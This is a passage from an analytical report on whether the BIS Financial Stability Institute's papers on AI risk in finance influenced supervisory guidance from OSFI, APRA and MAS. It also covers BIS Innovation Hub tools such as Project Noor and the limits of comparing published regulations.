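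One of the FSB's worked examples shows how the controls fit together. A retail lender wants to use a machine learning model with hundreds of inputs. The model performs somewhat better than the old one, but the lender cannot fully explain it and worries that it may break consumer law. Its compliance experts remove inputs that are harmless in themselves but closely related to characteristics the lender may not use. The lender also sets higher performance standards, monitors the model frequently and runs the old model alongside it for comparison. It still uses explanation techniques, aware that they can mislead when inputs are related to one another. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would probably object to little of this. However, the individual measures are familiar from ordinary model risk management, so we cannot tell from the example where the FSB got them.

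The FSB took comments until 22 July and released its guidance in mid-October 2026, again with 12 sound practices, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026). The two FSI citations are in the June draft. They are evidence of what the drafters had used by then, but the final guidance may have added or dropped references.

### The Innovation Hub's tools for supervisors

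The FSB's section on explainability gives more space to the BIS Innovation Hub than to the FSI. It cites Occasional Paper 24 in a footnote and devotes a box to the Hub's Project Noor, which is meant to give supervisors software for examining the AI models that banks use. The Hub's Hong Kong centre leads the work with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, according to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor*. The FSB also lists the Saudi Central Bank as a partner.

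The Hub's starting point was that new regulations require high-risk AI in finance to be explainable, but supervisors have no common, practical way to check whether it is. If a bank uses AI to approve mortgages, the FSI's papers help a supervisor see what other countries require of such a bank, such as what it must document and what reasons it must give rejected applicants. But the supervisor still has to rely largely on the bank's own account of the model. With a tool like Noor, the supervisor could investigate which factors affected a decision, how much a small change in income would alter it, and whether the bank treats similar customers consistently.

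An independent check is valuable because the bank chooses its own explanation method. In the earlier example, a bank could report that debt added 6 or 8 points to the applicant's risk, and a supervisor without a tool could not tell how much the choice of method affected the figure. But Noor will also use explanation techniques, so it is likely to share the weaknesses that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe. A supervisor who sees a clear chart of the factors behind a decision may place too much trust in an inaccurate explanation.

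The BIS Innovation Hub does not intend Noor, its explainability project, to prescribe standards, and it leaves firms responsible for explaining their models. The Hub had announced Noor by 18 August 2025, three weeks before the FSI published Occasional Paper 24, so the published paper cannot have prompted the project. The Hub's description of Noor does not list the FSI as a partner or mention any FSI papers. The two parts of the BIS were working on explainability at the same time and may well have talked to each other, but the description mentions no joint work.

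Most of the Hub's other AI work is further from the FSI's subject because it concerns how authorities themselves use AI. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a BIS report for the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, describes uses in statistics, monetary policy, payments and supervision, with Hub projects as examples. One of these, Project Spectrum, deals with inflation.

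Banks usually look for money laundering with fixed rules, such as an alert for any large cash deposit. According to the BIS, it is not unusual for 95% or more of these alerts to be false. Criminals can also avoid triggering them by splitting a large sum into many small transfers. Each bank sees only its own customers' payments, but a laundering network may use several banks in different countries. The Hub's Project Aurora tested whether machine learning could find such networks in payments data combined from many institutions. It used artificial data to avoid exposing real customers.

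*Project AISE*, run by the BIS Innovation Hub's Toronto centre, is closer to everyday supervision. It explores how supervisors could use AI to analyse large amounts of material, starting with the oversight of retail payments. It also relies on artificial data, and was still under way as of April 2026.

Supervisors who adopt such tools face a problem similar to one the FSI has studied in banks. If a model flags a bank's data as suspicious, the supervisor needs to know why before acting. The BIS describes one approach from central banks' statistical work. A model picks out unusual entries, human experts review them, and the experts' corrections help to improve the model.

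## How far have the papers shaped supervisory guidance, and what limits them?

Recent guidance from the financial supervisors of Canada, Singapore and Australia contains much of what the FSI's AI papers recommended, but there is no good evidence that any of the three acted because of the papers. The supervisors attribute their guidance mainly to their own reviews of firms and to comments from industry, and Canada's supervisor had published a draft before the FSI made most of its recommendations. The papers are limited by their method of comparing published documents, which shows what the rules require in a few countries but not whether firms follow them.

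### What would count as influence

A supervisor's guideline may tell banks to explain AI decisions to their customers, as the FSI had suggested. If it cites the FSI paper, the drafters evidently knew the paper, though they may have added the citation after writing the passage. If it gives the same advice without a citation, the drafters may not have known the paper, because both texts may draw on the same earlier document. Shared advice is stronger evidence of influence when the advice is unusual. Almost every authority makes the board responsible for AI, so two texts that both do so may be unrelated.

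A statement by the supervisor that it relied on the paper would be better evidence, because it would address why the rule was made. The best evidence would show that a change would not have happened without the paper. That would require something like a series of drafts in which a requirement appears only after the drafters had read the FSI's work, and some reason to think that industry comments or another country's rules would not have led to the same result. Supervisors keep most such records internal, but Canada's supervisor has published enough to rule out some explanations.

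### What the FSI recommended to national authorities

Crisanto and colleagues had loan and insurance underwriting in mind when they chose the six areas in Insights 63, which range from governance to outside suppliers. They left each authority to judge whether its existing rules were enough.

The expertise a firm needs, for instance, depends on how it uses AI. A bank that uses a language model only for low-risk tasks does not have to employ data scientists who fully understand such models. But directors who are supposed to challenge AI-driven lending decisions need some familiarity with the technology. New types of provider also raise a question of responsibility. A technology company may deal with the borrower while a partner bank makes the credit decision using a third company's model. It is unclear which of the three has to explain a rejection to the borrower.

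Insights 73 goes into more detail on data. Crisanto and colleagues suggest that authorities set clear standards for accuracy and completeness and expect firms to check their data quality continuously. Firms would also need effective plans for responding to security incidents, and their suppliers would have to be more open about data lineage, meaning where the data came from and what happened to them. The authors also want financial and data protection authorities to cooperate in a structured way, since both may have rules for the same customer records.

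### Later guidance in Canada, Australia and Singapore

Canada's federal financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published *Guideline E-23* in 2025. The guideline covers the management of model risk, including the risk from AI models, and takes effect in May 2027. In April 2026, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) wrote to the firms it supervises about weaknesses in how they handle AI. The table compares both documents with Insights 63.

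| Area | Suggestion in Insights 63 | Canada | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Allocate responsibility across the AI life cycle; consider specifying the role of human intervention | Separate roles for a model's owner, developer, reviewer, approver and user | Ownership across the life cycle; human involvement in high-risk decisions |
| Skills | Clarify what expertise firms need | Staff with suitable skills, particularly for new technologies such as AI | Boards that can challenge management on AI; auditors who can assess AI systems |
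| Model risk | Cover all types of model; give guidance on choosing explanation techniques | All models that carry risk; explainability requirements that vary with the use | Continuous monitoring, in proportion to the importance of the use |
| Data | Check whether existing rules are enough | Accurate, representative and traceable data | Checks that cover data governance together with other risks |
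| New providers | Review the rules for technology firms that offer financial services | Applies only to federally regulated firms | Applies only to firms APRA regulates |
| Suppliers | Consider direct oversight of large AI and cloud companies | Firms validate and monitor suppliers' models | Firms map their supply chains and plan for a supplier's failure |

The two documents overlap heavily with the FSI papers, but mostly on points that were already common in financial regulation. Neither adopts the FSI's bolder suggestions, which concern new providers and direct oversight of suppliers. This isn't strong evidence against influence, because a supervisor may need new legal powers to act on those suggestions.

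OSFI published its draft in November 2023, more than a year before Insights 63. The draft extended the guideline from deposit-taking institutions to all the financial institutions OSFI regulates, and to all their models. Insights 63 later recommended similarly broad coverage to authorities whose rules applied only to capital models. OSFI also published its replies to comments on the draft, with reasons for many of the changes it made. Neither the replies nor the main text of the guideline mentions the FSI.

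The closest specific match is on how to approve changes to models that keep learning, which Prenio and Yong had discussed in 2021. Respondents in Canada raised the same problem, and OSFI told firms to set their own criteria for deciding when a self-learning model has materially changed. However, any bank with such a model would face this problem when it had to get changes approved, whether or not its staff had read the FSI's paper.

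APRA based its letter on a review of selected large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. The letter does not mention the FSI, and its only footnote refers to government advice on advanced AI models and cyber security. Many of its expectations follow directly from the review's findings. For example, APRA saw boards relying too heavily on suppliers' presentations, and now expects directors to understand AI well enough to challenge what they hear. Insights 63 had made a similar point about boards 16 months earlier, but APRA hardly needed the FSI to identify a problem it had seen in its own review.

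MAS, Singapore's supervisor, consulted on guidelines for AI risk from November 2025. It said that the draft built on its own work, namely a 2024 review of how key banks use AI and extensive consultation with industry, according to RegTech Analyst's *MAS unveils new AI risk management guidelines*. The final guidelines, issued in October 2026, tell firms to assign clear responsibility for AI risks, manage them throughout the life cycle and control the risks from third-party AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

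MAS intended the guidelines to complement its 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* notes. Insights 63 draws on those principles, for instance on customers' ability to have an AI decision reviewed, so the clearest influence here is that of MAS on the FSI. MAS was also one of the four authorities that Prenio and Yong interviewed for the first FSI paper. It evidently knew of the FSI's work, and a citation in the guidelines would show little more than that.

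### How explainability travelled

Explainability shows how hard it is to establish who influenced whom. In 2011, two US banking regulators told banks to check that their models' reports are accurate, complete and informative, and noted that decision-makers and model developers may interpret a report differently. US agencies revised this guidance in April 2026. In 2021, the US standards agency NIST published four voluntary principles: an AI system should give reasons for its outputs, users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should accurately reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for.

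In Insights 63, Crisanto and colleagues used NIST's principles to organise their findings from national documents, including those from the US, the EU, Singapore, Hong Kong and Qatar. They noted that rules on model risk did not always explicitly require explanations. They suggested that authorities define the basic concepts and explain which qualities matter when a firm chooses an explanation technique and judges how well it works.

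Respondents in Canada asked OSFI for more guidance on explainability in a consultation that closed on 22 March 2024. Insights 63 came out almost nine months later, so it cannot have prompted the request. OSFI responded by adding explainability throughout the final guideline. The level of explainability a firm must require now depends on factors such as the model's purpose, how autonomously it works and how much it affects customers. A model that decides on mortgages would normally need to be easier to explain than one that sorts internal documents.

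OSFI's drafters could still have consulted Insights 63 before they finished the guideline in September 2025, but they did not adopt its most specific advice. OSFI does not define explainability in its list of key terms and gives no criteria for choosing between explanation techniques. What it did write could equally have come from the respondents, NIST or the older US guidance.

Canada is also one of the five countries whose guidelines the FSI examined in Occasional Paper 24, which appeared in the same month as the final guideline. A supervisor elsewhere who borrows from that paper may be borrowing a Canadian idea. The FSI would have helped to spread the idea, which is part of its job, but readers couldn't tell this from the content or wording of the supervisor's guidance unless it cited the paper.

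### What a document review misses

The standards set by APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, apply to any technology, so a review of its published rules would find that they cover AI. Most of the firms APRA examined knew this, but few had applied the standards to their use of AI. APRA found weak monitoring of AI models after launch and weak arrangements for retiring them. Few firms had tested how they would replace an important AI supplier.

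These findings bear on one of the main conclusions of Insights 63, that existing financial rules already address most of the risks from AI. The rules may cover those risks on paper while firms fall well short of complying. Crisanto and colleagues were aware of this gap, and the subjects they left for further research included how firms had actually improved their risk management and how supervisors oversee AI.

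The main argument for document review is that it gives supervisors wording they can copy or adapt. Surveys reach more countries but usually provide less detail. The OECD's early 2024 survey covered 49 member and non-member jurisdictions, so it could show how common plans for new rules were, which a sample of seven could not. But a country's answer that it plans no new rules doesn't show what its current rules require. Crisanto and colleagues read the documents and found that Qatar's central bank requires firms to give the person overseeing a high-risk AI system a way to interrupt it, such as a "stop" button.

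Surveys of firms show practice better than regulations do. The European Banking Authority asked European institutions how they make their models explainable. Of the respondents, 40% used the averaging method based on Shapley values, 28% relied on better reporting and documentation, 20% on graphical tools, and 8% on sensitivity analysis, which tests how the output changes when an input does. A supervisor setting standards for explanation techniques would need this information and could not get it from regulations.

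The FSI's papers also use such surveys, but the available ones are not always specific to finance. Insights 63 cites a 2023 survey of 1,240 respondents in 87 jurisdictions, 78% of whom used AI models from third parties. The respondents came from many industries, so the figure is only a rough guide to banks and insurers. Crisanto and colleagues acknowledged that there was no authoritative source on the subject.

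The selection of countries also limits the papers. They cover places that have published something relevant, which are not typical. Insights 63 cites Stanford University research showing that only 32 of 128 countries had passed any law related to AI between 2016 and 2023. Crisanto and colleagues see early signs of convergence in Insights 73, but only among the authorities they reviewed. Those authorities may be converging while most of the world has no position at all. For a supervisor about to write its first guideline, though, the countries with published rules are the useful ones to read about.

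The headings a paper uses to sort guidance can also affect its findings. Prenio and Yong treated ethics as a separate theme in 2021. Three years later, Crisanto and colleagues found explicit coverage of ethics less evident and placed much of it under governance and accountability. Authorities may have changed their emphasis, but the same text on a code of conduct, for example, could count as ethics in one paper and governance in the next. Any comparison needs some headings, and readers can check the sorting against the documents the papers cite, though few busy supervisors are likely to do so.

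The findings also go out of date quickly. Insights 63 relied on a draft law in China, a bill in Brazil and an IAIS paper that was still out for consultation and was finished seven months later. While Canada and Singapore were completing their guidelines, the FSI published three more AI papers, but each dealt with a narrower subject, so none fully updates the comparison in Insights 63. Surveys have the same weakness. The OECD asked in early 2024 about governments' plans, which can change at any time.

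### Advice that nobody has to follow

APRA warned that it would take stronger action against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately, including enforcement where appropriate. The FSI may give similar advice on human oversight, but only APRA can penalise a bank for ignoring it. The FSI's advice matters only if authorities with such powers adopt it, and the Canadian, Australian and Singaporean cases do not show that they have.

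There are good reasons to keep some guidance voluntary. In 2024, Crisanto and colleagues reported that Singapore, the UK and the US thought it too early to regulate AI forcefully, because the technology was still changing. Brazil, China, the EU and Qatar had instead passed or were preparing legislation, which gives firms more clarity and authorities more power to enforce. Singapore has since moved towards more detailed expectations. MAS also intends to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little human involvement (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

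A staff paper also does not have to wait for an international committee to agree. The FSI published Occasional Paper 28 five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. OSFI's guideline, which had to go through consultation and give firms time to prepare, will take almost three and a half years from draft to entry into force. But APRA was faster than the FSI, discussing the threat from Mythos in its letter of 30 April, the same month Anthropic announced the model.

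Some industry critics say supervisors are asking for too much. ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, objected that MAS's draft could require full AI governance even for low-impact internal tools, such as anomaly detectors. Respondents in Canada likewise asked OSFI to narrow its definition of a model. Insights 63's warning about broad definitions of AI supports these complaints.

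Both supervisors kept a broad scope and addressed the worry about trivial tools through proportionality. OSFI lets firms exempt models with negligible risk from most of the requirements. MAS's final guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, but firms may adapt their approach to their own risks. This seems reasonable, though each firm has to decide what is trivial and defend that decision if its supervisor disagrees.

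Firms that responded to OSFI also wanted clearer rules on suppliers that refuse to share documentation. OSFI replied that each firm must obtain what it needs. A small insurer may have little chance of persuading a large technology company to disclose more. Crisanto and colleagues had pointed out that a supplier may withhold such information to protect its intellectual property, and that a firm might then have to rely more on testing the model from outside, for example by varying its inputs or comparing it with other models.

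Voluntary guidance also does little to prevent fragmentation. In Insights 73, Crisanto and colleagues warn of this risk for data and call for closer cooperation between authorities, but they can't require it. An international bank may already face APRA's expectations in Australia and will have to follow OSFI's guideline in Canada from May 2027. In Singapore, MAS's requirements on oversight and risk management systems follow in October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capabilities a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority opened consultation on Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.
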